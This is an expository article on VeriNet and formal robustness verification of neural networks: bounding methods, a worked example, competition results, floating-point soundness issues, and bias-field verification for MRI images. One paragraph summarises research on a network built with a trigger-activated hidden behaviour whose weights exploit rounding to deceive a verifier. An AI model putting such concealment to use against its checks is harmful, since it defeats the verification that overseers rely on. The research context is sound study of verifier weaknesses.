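# Patrick Henriksen's verification work and what it shows about formal robustness guarantees for neural networks

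## What VeriNet proves about a neural network, and how

Formal verification of a neural network means trying to prove mathematically that the network behaves as intended on every input in a specified set. VeriNet is a program that attempts such proofs. Patrick Henriksen began it in 2019 as a student at Imperial College London, mainly for networks that classify images.

Developers usually judge an image classifier by running it on images it did not see in training and counting the mistakes. The result covers only the images tested. In MNIST, a standard collection of grey-scale images of handwritten digits, each image has 784 pixels. If every pixel can stay as it is or become one brightness level lighter or darker, a single image has up to 3^784 versions, a number with 375 digits, and a person could not tell them apart. In *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*,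 a monograph on proof methods, Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025) object that developers check only a finite sample, while the set of unseen inputs can be huge and can include some that turn up often once the network is in use.

Some of those unseen inputs are adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly in a way that flips the network's answer. Henriksen's MSc report, *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search* (2019), shows one that VeriNet found. The network reads the original image as an 8 and the altered image as a 6, although the added noise is so faint that Henriksen magnified it ten times to make it visible.

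The following year, Henriksen and his supervisor, Alessio Lomuscio, published the algorithm in a conference paper of the same title (Henriksen and Lomuscio, 2020). Henriksen completed his doctorate at Imperial in 2023 with a thesis on proving that networks are robust, training them to be more robust, and repairing faults after training. By the time his doctoral centre interviewed him (STAI CDT, 2023), he had joined Safe Intelligence, a company spun out of Imperial, to continue the same work. In the interview, he explained "robust" as performing well when something disturbs the input, such as environmental noise, shifting light or a deteriorating sensor. Of these disturbances, noise is the closest to the input sets in VeriNet's first experiments.

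### The property to be proved

A feed-forward network passes numbers through a series of layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and applies a fixed function to the result. The most common function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In a ReLU network, every hidden unit, meaning every unit between the input and output layers, uses this function. The output layer produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer. f(x)_c denotes the score of class c on input x.

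The set of inputs is usually an L∞ ball. The L∞ ball of radius ε around an image x contains every image x' with |x'_i − x_i| ≤ ε for each pixel i. This ball is a box, because each pixel varies independently between its own lower and upper limits. A network is locally robust on the box, for the correct class c, if f(x')_c > f(x')_t for every x' in the box and every other class t. Any x' in the box that violates this inequality for some t is a counterexample.

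Local robustness is one kind of input-output property. In *DEEPSPLIT*, the 2021 paper on VeriNet's successor, Henriksen and Lomuscio define such a property as a box on the inputs together with linear inequalities on the outputs, joined by "and" and "or". The output condition could be "the output stays below 5", or "either the first score is below the second or it is below the third". Anything a user wants to prove must fit this form, and many everyday requirements do not. For example, "the network recognises pedestrians" does not specify a box of inputs.

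A proof of local robustness covers only one image and the inputs close to it, so each new image needs its own proof. A global property is a stronger guarantee and covers inputs without reference to any particular example. Singh and colleagues point out that global properties are hard even to specify for images and text, because a single pixel has no meaning on its own.

### What each answer means

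A sound verifier never answers "safe" when a counterexample exists. A complete verifier is sound and, given enough time, would also prove or disprove every property it is asked to check. An incomplete verifier may answer "unknown" for a property that is true, and running it for longer does not help, but it is usually faster and can handle larger networks.

VeriNet has four possible answers:

- "Safe": no input in the box violates the property.
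- "Unsafe": some input does, and VeriNet supplies it.
- "Timeout": the time limit ran out first. The network may be robust or not.
- "Underflow": VeriNet divided the problem as finely as it could and still reached no verdict, because the computer's arithmetic has limited precision. This too leaves the question open.

An "unsafe" answer is easier for an outsider to check than a "safe" one, because anyone can confirm it by running the network once on the counterexample. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the annual competition for these tools does this. The organisers run the network on each submitted counterexample in a fixed software environment. The input must lie exactly within the specified set. If the output misses the condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but the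 counterexample does not count as evidence against another tool's proof.

No single input can confirm a "safe" result from VeriNet, so trusting the result means trusting the algorithm and the code. While comparing VeriNet with an earlier verifier, Neurify, Henriksen and Lomuscio found a bug in Neurify that could have produced incorrect results for convolutional networks, the type common in image work. The competition penalizes incorrect results heavily. It awards 10 points for a correct "holds" or "violated" and none for a timeout or an "unknown", but deducts 150 for an incorrect result.

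### The VeriNet loop

VeriNet starts by computing bounds on the network's outputs over the whole box. Weighted sums are easy to bound, but ReLU is harder because it has a kink at zero. Suppose VeriNet has found that a unit's input z lies between l and u. If l is positive, the unit is on throughout the box and outputs z. If u is negative, the unit is off and outputs 0. VeriNet needs an approximation only when l < 0 < u, and it then encloses the unit's true output between two parallel lines of slope λ = u/(u − l). The lower line is λz and the upper line is λ(z − l), so the vertical gap between them is −λl.

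VeriNet then bounds each unit's value using error-based symbolic interval propagation, a method Henriksen adopted from Neurify. It carries one linear equation, written in terms of the network's input, forward through the lower lines. For each unit, it also records a separate error term, which is the amount the equation would change if that unit sat on its upper line instead. Later layers multiply both the equation and the errors by their weights, so an error may become negative. A later unit's value is therefore at least the minimum of its equation over the box plus the sum of its negative errors, and at most the maximum plus the sum of its positive errors.

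Keeping a separate error for each unit gives tighter bounds when two paths from the same unit meet again. Henriksen illustrates this with a toy network in which one ReLU feeds two others, with weights 1 and −1, and the output adds those two together. The output's true minimum is 0. An older scheme, which uses one equation for the lower bound and another for the upper, gives −1/4 because it allows the first unit to be on its upper and lower lines at the same time. With error terms, that unit's two contributions are 1/3 and −1/6. Their sum is positive, so it doesn't reduce the lower bound, which improves to −1/6. Plain interval arithmetic, which passes only a smallest and a largest value through each unit, happens to be exact for this network, but Henriksen reports that the symbolic methods usually do significantly better on all but the smallest networks.

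After computing output bounds, VeriNet looks for possible counterexamples. For each rival class t, it subtracts the equation and errors of the correct class c from those of t, error by error, to bound how far t's score could exceed c's. It then uses a linear-programming solver to search the box for an input at which this bound allows t's score to reach c's. Such a solver finds a point that satisfies a list of linear inequalities or establishes that none exists. If no such input exists for any rival, the network is safe and the program stops.

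If the solver returns an input, it may be a false alarm because the bounds are loose, so VeriNet runs the network on it to check. If the network classifies the input correctly, VeriNet starts a gradient descent search from it, since a real counterexample may lie close to a false one when the linear constraints approximate the network's behaviour. Each step adjusts the input to shrink f(x)_c − f(x)_t, then clips the result back into the box. The search can miss counterexamples, so failing to find one does not prove that none exists. This search was one of VeriNet's main additions to Neurify, which divided the problem immediately after a false alarm. Henriksen and Lomuscio credit the search with almost all of VeriNet's speed advantage on unsafe cases.

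When the question is still open, VeriNet picks one hidden unit and splits on it. For a ReLU this means two cases, one where the unit's input is at most zero and one where it is at least zero. In each case the unit is a straight line and its error disappears. The choice of unit goes by an impact score, computed from the errors at the output layer. Let E_c,h be the error that unit h contributes to the score of the correct class, E_t,h its error in the score of rival t, and T the set of rivals that the bounds have not yet excluded. The score of unit h is

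s(h) = |T| · |min(E_c,h, 0)| + Σ max(E_t,h, 0), summed over t in T.

The leading term measures how far the unit pulls down the lower bound of the correct class, and the sum measures how far it pushes up the upper bounds of the rival classes. The score includes the factor |T|, the number of remaining rivals, because a better bound for the correct class helps against all of them. Neurify split every undecided unit in one layer before moving to the next. VeriNet instead splits the unit with the highest score in any layer, which suits convolutional networks, where a small late layer may matter more than a large early one. Splitting a unit also tightens the lines drawn around units in later layers. The score omits this benefit, but DeepSplit later added an estimate of it.

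VeriNet then runs the propagation step again on both cases, with the new constraint added to the bounds and the linear program. The loop ends when VeriNet has proved every case safe, found a counterexample in one, or run out of time.

### Why the loop is complete for ReLU networks only

VeriNet is sound because each pair of lines encloses the true output of its unit, so the bounds at the output layer enclose the true scores. If those bounds rule out a counterexample, none exists. Splitting preserves soundness because the two cases together cover every possibility and VeriNet returns "safe" only when both are safe. Henriksen and Lomuscio state soundness as a theorem for all the networks that VeriNet accepts, assuming exact arithmetic.

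VeriNet is complete for ReLU networks because it has only finitely many cases to check. Once it has fixed a ReLU as on or off, that unit is exactly linear. When all N ReLUs are fixed, the whole network is linear within that case, so the bounds are exact and the linear program gives a definite answer. There are at most 2^N combinations of on and off, so for every true property of a ReLU network, VeriNet returns "safe" within some finite time limit. The theorem gives no useful estimate of that limit. Singh and colleagues note that checking robustness for feed-forward ReLU networks is NP-complete in general, which means that no known method solves every instance in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

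Sigmoid and Tanh are smooth S-shaped functions used in some networks instead of ReLU. VeriNet bounds them with a pair of lines too, choosing each line to minimise the area between it and the curve. For the upper line, it first tries the chord joining the two ends of the curve over the interval from l to u. If the chord dips below the curve, it tries the tangent at the interval's midpoint. If that tangent also cuts the curve, VeriNet approximates the tangent that passes through the curve's lower end, using an iteration that always gives a valid upper bound. Henriksen acknowledges that area is not quite the right thing to minimise, since the error term depends on the greatest distance between the lines, but this choice did much better than naive ones in his experiments.

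Splitting a Sigmoid or Tanh unit shortens its interval and brings the bounding lines closer to the curve. But each shorter piece is still curved, so some gap remains after any finite number of splits, whereas splitting ReLU units ends in a list of exact cases. A "safe" answer for a Sigmoid or Tanh network is still a proof, but VeriNet is not guaranteed to find a proof for every true property.

### A worked example

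A network small enough to check by hand shows the loop at work. The input is a single number x between −1 and 1, and there are two hidden units:

a1 = ReLU(x) and a2 = ReLU(x − 0.5).

Let the margin, the lead of the correct class over its only rival, be

m = 0.7 − a1 + 2·a2.

The property to prove is that m stays positive for every allowed x. It is true because the lowest value of m is 0.2, at x = 0.5.

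Plain interval arithmetic does not prove this. Over the allowed range, a1 lies between 0 and 1, and a2 between 0 and 0.5. The worst combination is a1 = 1 with a2 = 0, which gives a lower bound of 0.7 − 1 = −0.3. No input produces that combination, because a1 = 1 requires x = 1, and then a2 is 0.5. Interval arithmetic includes it anyway because it bounds a1 and a2 separately, even though both depend on the same x.

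VeriNet's lines do better. The input to a1 runs from −1 to 1, so the slope is 1/2, the lower line is 0.5x and the gap is 0.5. The input to a2 runs from −1.5 to 0.5, so the slope is 1/4, the lower line is 0.25x − 0.125 and the gap is 0.375. Putting the lower lines into the margin gives

0.7 − 0.5x + 2·(0.25x − 0.125) = 0.45.

The x terms cancel. The margin has weight −1 on a1 and 2 on a2, so the errors are −0.5 and +0.75. Only the negative error counts towards the lower bound, which is 0.45 − 0.5 = −0.05. This is much closer to the true minimum than −0.3, but it is still negative, so it doesn't prove that the margin is positive.

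Since the bound is −0.05 everywhere, the linear-programming solver can return any x as a possible counterexample. It might return x = 1, which would not be a real counterexample because the true margin there is 0.7. Gradient descent from x = 1 moves towards x = 0.5, where the margin is 0.2, and finds no negative margin. VeriNet then has to split, and the impact score selects a1, whose error is the one that lowers the bound.

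One split is not enough. VeriNet recomputes bounds only for layers after the split unit, so a2, which sits in the same layer, keeps its old lines. For x ≤ 0 the lower bound becomes 0.45 + 0.5x, which falls to −0.05 at x = −1. For x ≥ 0 it becomes 0.45 − 0.5x, which falls to −0.05 at x = 1. Splitting a2 as well leaves these cases:

| a1 | a2 | Range of x | Margin | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | −1 to 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
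| on | off | 0 to 0.5 | 0.7 − x | 0.2 |
| on | on | 0.5 to 1 | x − 0.3 | 0.2 |
| off | on | empty | – | – |

The minimum is positive in three of the four cases, and the fourth is empty because x cannot be both at most 0 and at least 0.5. The property therefore holds for every x in the range, including values no one has tested.

An incomplete verifier that used the same lines and never split would have stopped at −0.05 and returned "unknown" because its approximation is too loose, even though the property is true. If the constant were 0.8 instead of 0.7, the same single pass would give a bound of +0.05, which proves the property. If it were 0.4, the property would be false, with a margin of −0.1 at x = 0.5. An incomplete verifier without a counterexample search would return "unknown" there too, so its user could not tell the false property from the true one that it failed to prove.

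Better lines would not have helped. The tightest convex approximation of a single ReLU replaces the lower line with two constraints, that the output is at least 0 and at least z. On this example it gives −0.05 again, at x = 0.5. According to *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024), even the most accurate approximation that treats units one at a time is incomplete for ReLU networks in general. Treating a1 and a2 jointly would give the exact minimum of 0.2 here. This is consistent with a result in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) that joint approximations can represent every piecewise-linear function of one variable precisely with a single layer. The 2024 paper proves that joint approximations are also incomplete for networks in general, although dividing the input region into suitable pieces restores completeness.

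The number of cases can double with each added ReLU. Two units gave four combinations. The smallest network in VeriNet's first published tests has 48 ReLUs, which allows up to 2^48 combinations, about 280 trillion. Another has 4,804 ReLUs, which allows up to 2^4804 combinations, a number with 1,447 digits.

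## How large a network can be proved robust, from VeriNet to the verifiers of 2026

VeriNet has to check 2^N cases only in the worst case. It settles many questions after a few splits or none. Its success rate depends on the size of the network and, even more, on how much each pixel may change.

### VeriNet's results in 2020

Henriksen and Lomuscio allowed one hour per case. Their first tests used three fully connected MNIST networks with 48, 100 and 1,024 ReLUs. Of the cases they counted, 810 were safe, 453 were unsafe, and neither VeriNet nor Neurify could resolve 81. VeriNet found every counterexample in under a second. On most safe cases that needed splitting, it was about ten times as fast as Neurify. On a convolutional MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, VeriNet proved 49 of 50 images safe at ε = 1, 42 at ε = 5, one at ε = 10 and none at ε = 15.

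The largest test used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network had 56,384 ReLUs and classified 85.56% of its test images correctly. As far as Henriksen and Lomuscio knew, no complete method had verified a larger one. They tried 50 images at each radius:

| ε | Safe | Unsafe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 49 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 43 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 37 | 9 | 4 |
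| 0.5 | 0 | 13 | 37 |
| 1 | 0 | 23 | 27 |

The paper does not give the pixel scale for this table, but the results fit only a scale of 0 to 255. If pixels ran from 0 to 1, a ball of radius 1 would contain every possible image, including photographs of the other nine classes, so counterexamples would be trivial to find. Yet VeriNet left 27 images undecided.

One unit of ε is therefore one grey level, the smallest change that an ordinary image file can record. For any ε below 1, the original is the only input in the box around a stored image that can be saved in such a file. The 43 proofs at ε = 0.1 could matter to a system that feeds the network fractional values, for example after resizing a picture, but none of them covers a stored image other than the original. At ε = 1, where the box does contain other storable images, VeriNet proved none of the 50 images robust. The network has counterexamples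 for 23 of them, so no verifier could have proved those robust, and the other 27 remain open.

The sudden drop between 0.2 and 0.5 comes from looser bounds. A wider input box lets more ReLUs cross zero and widens the gap between the upper and lower linear bounds on each one, and later layers amplify those gaps.

### DeepSplit: choosing better splits

Henriksen and Lomuscio addressed this problem in 2021 by changing how the program picks the unit to split. Splitting a unit removes that unit's own error, which they call the direct effect, and VeriNet's impact score measured only that. The indirect effect is the improvement in later layers, where some units then stay on one side of zero and need no approximation, while others can be approximated by lines that fit more closely.

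DeepSplit estimates both, working backwards from the last hidden layer, where units have only a direct effect. The score of an earlier unit h is

s(h) = s_dir(h) + Σ α(h,k) · s(k), summed over all later units k.

α(h,k) is the estimated share of k's error that splitting h would remove. Suppose k's input has an upper bound of 0.6 and h contributes 0.3 to it. Splitting h would move that bound halfway to zero, where k is off throughout the box, so α is 0.5 and h receives half of k's score.

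DeepSplit made two other changes. It computes a second set of bounds by substituting backwards from the output, and keeps whichever bound is tighter at each unit. It also gives the linear-programming solver a variable for each unit's error, so that the error must take the same value in every constraint. The older version assumed the worst value in each split constraint separately. To measure each contribution, Henriksen and Lomuscio switched the three techniques off in turn on an MNIST network with two layers of 256 ReLUs:

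| Version | Cases solved | Time (seconds) | Average branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete DeepSplit | 75 | 31.6 | 8,643 |
| Older split constraints | 75 | 184.7 | 82,966 |
| No indirect score | 75 | 429.9 | 174,040 |
| No backward bounds | 72 | 5,568.3 | 1,470,569 |

The indirect score cut the number of branches by a factor of 20. The backward bounds cut it by a factor of 170, although the paper's title names the splitting method. These figures come from one small network, so the proportions could differ on others.

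On fully connected networks, DeepSplit was 90 times as fast as VeriNet and 157 times as fast as another verifier, nnenum. On convolutional networks, it was 12.3 times as fast as VeriNet and 7.4 times as fast as nnenum. These figures compare each tool's fastest cases, which may not be the same cases. On the convolutional networks, the verifier ERAN, in its complete mode, proved more cases safe than DeepSplit (251 to 240) but found far fewer counterexamples (3 to 42).

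### From second place to absent

The annual competition compares VeriNet with other groups' verifiers. Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*, describe the 2020 event as friendly, with no winner. Teams ran their own tools on machines with 4 to 40 processors. In 2021 the organisers ran every tool themselves on hardware of equal cost. VeriNet, which by then included DeepSplit, came second of twelve. Bak, Liu and Johnson (2021), in *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)*, give its score as 705.0, against 779.7 for the winner, α,β-CROWN, a verifier built by a group of American universities. VeriNet was the only tool in the top four that ran without a graphics processor (GPU).

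In the 2022 competition, VeriNet came third, behind α,β-CROWN and MN-BaB. All three used GPUs. Bound propagation consists largely of matrix multiplication, so a GPU can process many branches at once. VeriNet is not among the thirteen tools in the 2026 competition. Henriksen's employer, Safe Intelligence, helped pay for that competition's computing.

The 2026 winner was again α,β-CROWN. According to Ladner and colleagues, it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or 94%. That figure needs care, because nearly a third of the questions come from a single benchmark, safeNLP, whose networks have about 4,000 parameters (adjustable numbers) and 30 inputs. A selection of the benchmarks shows how little the parameter count reveals about difficulty:

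| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, photographs | 138 million | 1 to 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| CIFAR-100, photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| safeNLP, sentences | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |

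VGG16, an image classifier from 2014, is the largest network in the competition, with 138 million parameters. But its benchmark has only 18 questions, and some of them allow only one pixel to change. Others allow all 150,528 input values to change, but the competition report gives no radius for them, so the size of the guarantee is unclear. Another benchmark, MetaRoom, tests whether a classifier withstands small camera movements, and it does give examples of its limits, such as a hundredth of a millimetre. α,β-CROWN settled 99 of its 100 questions.

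The vision transformers are tiny by current standards. Their designers cut the number of layers and attention heads so that verifiers could handle them, yet α,β-CROWN still left 77 of the 200 questions open at a perturbation of one grey level. These questions are harder than average because the designers had removed images that a simple method could prove robust or an attack could break. Henriksen's own largest result, on a medical network with 6.5 million ReLUs, also depended on a much narrower set of inputs than if every pixel could vary independently.

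Vibecheck came second with 3,108 questions settled, well ahead of PyRAT, which came third with 2,679. Vibecheck received no penalty for an incorrect result. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. It combines known techniques with a GPU-based splitting routine that its developers describe as "maybe new". Two people can now direct an AI to write a competitive verifier, which once took a research group years, so it is more pressing to know whether the code is right.

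### Networks built to be proved

Progress has also come from changing the networks. In *Verification-friendly Networks* (2023), Francesco Leofante, Henriksen and Lomuscio replaced ReLU with the parametric ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a learned slope a instead of setting them to zero. If a lies between 0 and 1, the function bends less sharply at zero, and the gap between VeriNet's two lines is 1 − a times the gap for ReLU. Tighter bounds mean fewer splits, and VeriNet timed out less often on these networks.

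*Repairing Misclassifications in Neural Networks Using Limited Data* (Henriksen, Leofante and Lomuscio, 2022) presents a related method for correcting known mistakes. The method adjusts a network's weights until it classifies a given list of inputs correctly, and tries to preserve its other answers. It does not need the original training data. The repair covers only the listed inputs, so a verifier would still have to check whether the network classifies the points around them correctly.

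The 2026 competition shows how far training for provability can go. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University submitted six convolutional networks trained with a method that Lomuscio helped to develop. Before the competition, α,β-CROWN ran for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images per network. Certified accuracy in the table is the share of images that the network classified correctly and the verifier proved robust. The last column adds the images on which the verifier timed out, which gives the highest certified accuracy that more computing time could reach.

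| Data and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
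| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

A radius of 2/255 is two grey levels. The first network is nearly as accurate as the one VeriNet was tested on in 2020, and α,β-CROWN proved it robust on about two thirds of all test images, at twice the radius at which VeriNet had proved nothing. Better verifiers and better training both contributed, but the two sets of results do not show how much each contributed.

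The verifier timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 questions across the six networks. At two grey levels, the wide CNN-7 has the lower certified accuracy of the pair, but it could be the more robust network because one question in seven is still open. At eight grey levels, the CNN-7's certified accuracy is 21.7 percentage points below its standard accuracy. Timeouts explain at most 1.34 of those points and real counterexamples explain the rest, so the verifier is no longer the main obstacle. Standard accuracy has also fallen to 57.19%, so a user who wants the wider guarantee must accept a network that misclassifies more than four in ten unperturbed images.

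### Why some questions stay hard

Searching for a counterexample in a ReLU network is NP-complete, so faster hardware and better splitting do not remove the worst case. The search is this hard because a small network can encode a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. Each clause in the puzzle joins three true-or-false variables, some of them negated, with "or", and the task is to make every clause true at once. The competition's SAT ReLU benchmark turns such puzzles into networks with one hidden layer.

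In a simple version of the encoding, each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. The clause "x1 or not x2 or x3" becomes the unit ReLU(x2 − x1 − x3), which outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The first output is 1 minus the sum of these units, so it reaches 1 only when every clause holds. The second output rules out fractional inputs by summing ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) over all variables, where each term is zero at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between. The inputs that give a first output of at least 1 and a second output of at most 0 are then exactly the solutions to the puzzle.

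A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network could therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, and through 3-SAT every problem in NP. Finding a counterexample is itself in NP, because once we know which ReLUs are on, one linear program can check for a counterexample with those states. Lance Fortnow reports in "The Exponential Time Refutation" (October 2026) that OpenAI released a machine-checked refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT needs exponential time. Lower bounds for verification that assume the hypothesis lose their support, but P versus NP remains open.

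NP-completeness is about the hardest networks of each size, so a particular network may still be easy to verify. Four tools in the 2026 competition settled all 100 SAT ReLU questions, which have up to 100 variables each.

### Whether a "safe" answer can be trusted

VeriNet's soundness theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but computers use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers. Henriksen and Lomuscio acknowledged in 2020 that VeriNet, Neurify and Marabou were not sound for floating-point arithmetic. They added that they knew of no published case where this had mattered for robustness.

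Researchers soon found such cases. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Kai Jia and Martin Rinard searched near the edge of what a complete verifier could prove, and found inputs that the running network misclassified inside a set that had supposedly been proved robust. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Dániel Zombori and colleagues built a network with a hidden behaviour that a trigger in the image activates, and chose its weights so that rounding concealed the behaviour from the verifier. The first attack shows that an honest developer can receive a false proof for a borderline image. The second matters when the supplier of a network may have designed it to deceive the verifier.

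A verifier can guard against rounding errors by always rounding its bounds outwards, but according to Bak and colleagues this can take up to 64 times as long as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. VeriNet used ordinary arithmetic. In the 2021 competition only ERAN rounded outwards throughout its own calculations, though not inside the external solver it called.

Several tools contradicted each other that year. The rules did not yet require counterexamples, so the organisers settled disputes by methods such as a majority vote. From 2022, a tool that answered "violated" had to supply the violating input. Editions before 2026 still tolerated small breaches of the specification, so one tool could prove a property while another "refuted" it with a point just outside the permitted set, and both could be right. The stricter 2026 rule on inputs prevents this. Ladner and colleagues concede that the reference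 run used to judge a counterexample is also subject to rounding, so verdicts very close to a boundary can still depend on the software.

These rules catch a false "safe" only if somebody finds a counterexample. Two benchmarks avoid this problem by fixing the answers in advance. In SAT ReLU, half the puzzles have a solution and half do not. SoundnessBench contains counterexamples designed so that the usual gradient search misses them. α,β-CROWN received its only penalty of the competition on SoundnessBench, where the verifier NeuralSAT received eight.

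The full table of incorrect results lists 955 for Agate, 94 for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum, 14 for SuperSimple, 10 for ACT, 2 for SobolBox and 1 each for CORA and α,β-CROWN. The table also counts missing counterexamples, so it overstates the number of false proofs. Agate's developer blames a late bug that spoiled the counterexamples the tool submitted.

The table can also contain undetected errors. SobolBox samples a network's outputs and answers "safe" if the sampled range contains no violation. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound", yet the competition credited it with 204 of them because no other tool had shown them to be wrong. There is a similar doubt about the vision transformer benchmark, where ACT answered "safe" on all 200 questions and α,β-CROWN did so on 123. ACT may have a better method for transformers, but the benchmark's designers had already removed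 the images they could attack, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound tools.

A more direct remedy is for the verifier to output a proof that a separate, much simpler program can check. For a ReLU network, the proof can list the cases and give a short contradiction for each. In the worked example above, one case has a1 on and a2 off, with x at most 0.5 and a margin of 0.7 − x. A counterexample there would need 0.7 − x ≤ 0. Adding this to x ≤ 0.5 gives 0.7 ≤ 0.5, which is false. The checker only has to confirm that the cases cover every possibility and that each sum is right. It can do this in exact arithmetic, without trusting the solver, the GPU code or whoever wrote them. Some verifiers already produce such proofs, including one by Hai Duong, ThanhVu Nguyen and Matthew Dwyer that uses a version of NeuralSAT's approach. The competition does not yet require them, but Ladner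 and colleagues describe requiring a proof with every "safe" answer as a longer-term goal.

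## Bias fields in medical images, and the gap between pixel noise and real-world safety

A robustness proof can be correct and still cover few of the images a network will process. In an L∞ ball, each pixel may change independently of its neighbours, usually by an amount too small to see. Random sensor noise is roughly like this, but most other disturbances are not. When a cloud covers the sun, every pixel in a photograph darkens at once, by far more than one or two grey levels. A ball of radius 2/255 around the original photograph excludes the darkened version but includes countless faint speckle patterns that no change in the light could cause.

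MRI scans often have a bias field, a smooth variation in brightness across the image. It comes from imperfect scanner hardware and from the patient's body interacting with the magnetic fields, and it can make the same tissue look brighter on one side of the head. *Domain-randomized deep learning for neuroimage analysis* (2025) puts the variation at 10–20% across the image. For a white pixel, 10% is about 25 grey levels, three times the widest radius in the 2026 training results above. Bias fields also affect chest X-rays, where few researchers had studied whether networks withstand them, according to *Bias Field Poses a Threat to DNN-based X-Ray Recognition* (2020).

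### Turning a bias field into a network layer

Henriksen, Hammernik and colleagues (2021), in *Bias Field Robustness Verification of Large Neural Image Classifiers*, extended VeriNet to prove robustness against bias fields. They describe a bias field by a polynomial in the pixel's position. In an image of n rows and m columns, the pixel in row i and column j becomes

x'_ij = x_ij · Σ a_tg (i/n)^t (j/m)^g, summed over t and g from 0 to 3.

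The polynomial has 16 coefficients. If a_00 is 1 and the other 15 are 0, the image doesn't change. Changing a_00 alone makes the whole image brighter or darker, and the other coefficients make the change vary smoothly across the image.

For a given image, every x_ij is a known number, so each new pixel is a weighted sum of the 16 coefficients. A fully connected layer computes weighted sums, so the formula can become an extra layer in front of the classifier. The combined network takes the coefficients as inputs and outputs the usual class scores. If each coefficient has a lower and an upper limit, the allowed inputs form a box, and an existing verifier can handle the problem without changes. The layer's weights depend on the image's pixel values, so each image needs its own combined network.

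Sixteen inputs take much less computation to handle than thousands of pixels, because symbolic bounds carry one coefficient per input for every unit. In *Robust Training of Neural Networks against Bias Field Perturbations*, Henriksen and Lomuscio (2023) equate the computation for their bounds to n_b + 2n_i + 3 ordinary passes through the network, where n_i is the number of inputs and n_b the number of output bounds. With ten output bounds, that is 45 passes for 16 inputs and 6,157 for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. An input box with 16 ranges is also easier to divide, because halving a few of them shrinks the box considerably, while the same step hardly changes a box with 3,072.

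The extended program, VeriNetBF, splits the input box in this way and runs on a GPU. It could analyse networks with up to 11 million parameters and 6.5 million ReLUs, 115 times as many ReLUs as in VeriNet's largest test in 2020. The data came from CIFAR-10, the photograph collection ImageNet and New York University's fastMRI scans.

The VeriNet team later submitted a CIFAR-10 version of the bias field test to the annual verification competition. It had 72 images, about 45,000 units per network and a time limit of five minutes per image. According to *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022), VeriNet proved 69 images robust, found a counterexample for one and left two undecided. α,β-CROWN had the same totals.

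The radius in this benchmark, ε = 0.06, limits the coefficients, not the pixels. The coefficient a_00 can range from 0.94 to 1.06, and each of the other 15 can be up to ε/15, or 0.004, away from zero. In the corner where i = n and j = m, all 16 terms have their full effect, so the brightness can change by up to 12%, enough to darken a white pixel by 31 grey levels. To cover these images with pixel noise, a verifier would need an L∞ ball of radius 31/255, nearly four times the largest radius in the 2026 training results.

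The variation within a single image is smaller. The a_00 term affects every pixel equally, so only the other 15 terms can make one part brighter than another, and together they contribute at most 0.06. The 69 proofs therefore cover variation of about 6% across a photograph, less than the 10–20% typical of MRI.

### Training against bias fields

Two years after the verification paper, Henriksen and Lomuscio trained networks to withstand bias fields. During training, their program bounds how far any wrong class's score could exceed the right class's score over all allowed coefficients, and adds that bound to the loss. The leading method for pixel noise computes the bounds inside the network by interval arithmetic, which they showed works poorly for bias fields.

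Their argument uses the simplest case, in which every pixel shifts by the same amount a, between −λ and λ. A unit that subtracts one pixel from another cancels the shift, because (x1 + a) − (x2 + a) = x1 − x2. Interval arithmetic bounds the two pixels separately, so it allows the difference to vary by up to 2λ in either direction. They prove that interval arithmetic gives exactly the same output bounds for a brightness shift as for independent pixel noise of the same radius, although the shift allows far fewer images. Symbolic bounds keep a in the equations, so the shift still cancels, at least until the first ReLU that needs an approximation.

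They compared the two methods on CIFAR-10 and on 7,023 slices of brain scans, each of which belongs to one of four tumour classes. The MRI network had 311,000 ReLUs. The table gives the share of test images proved robust:

| Data | ε | Ordinary training | Interval bounds | Symbolic bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 65.7% | 77.8% | 81.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 5.7% | 64.9% | 75.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 40 | 0.0% | 35.2% | 62.9% |
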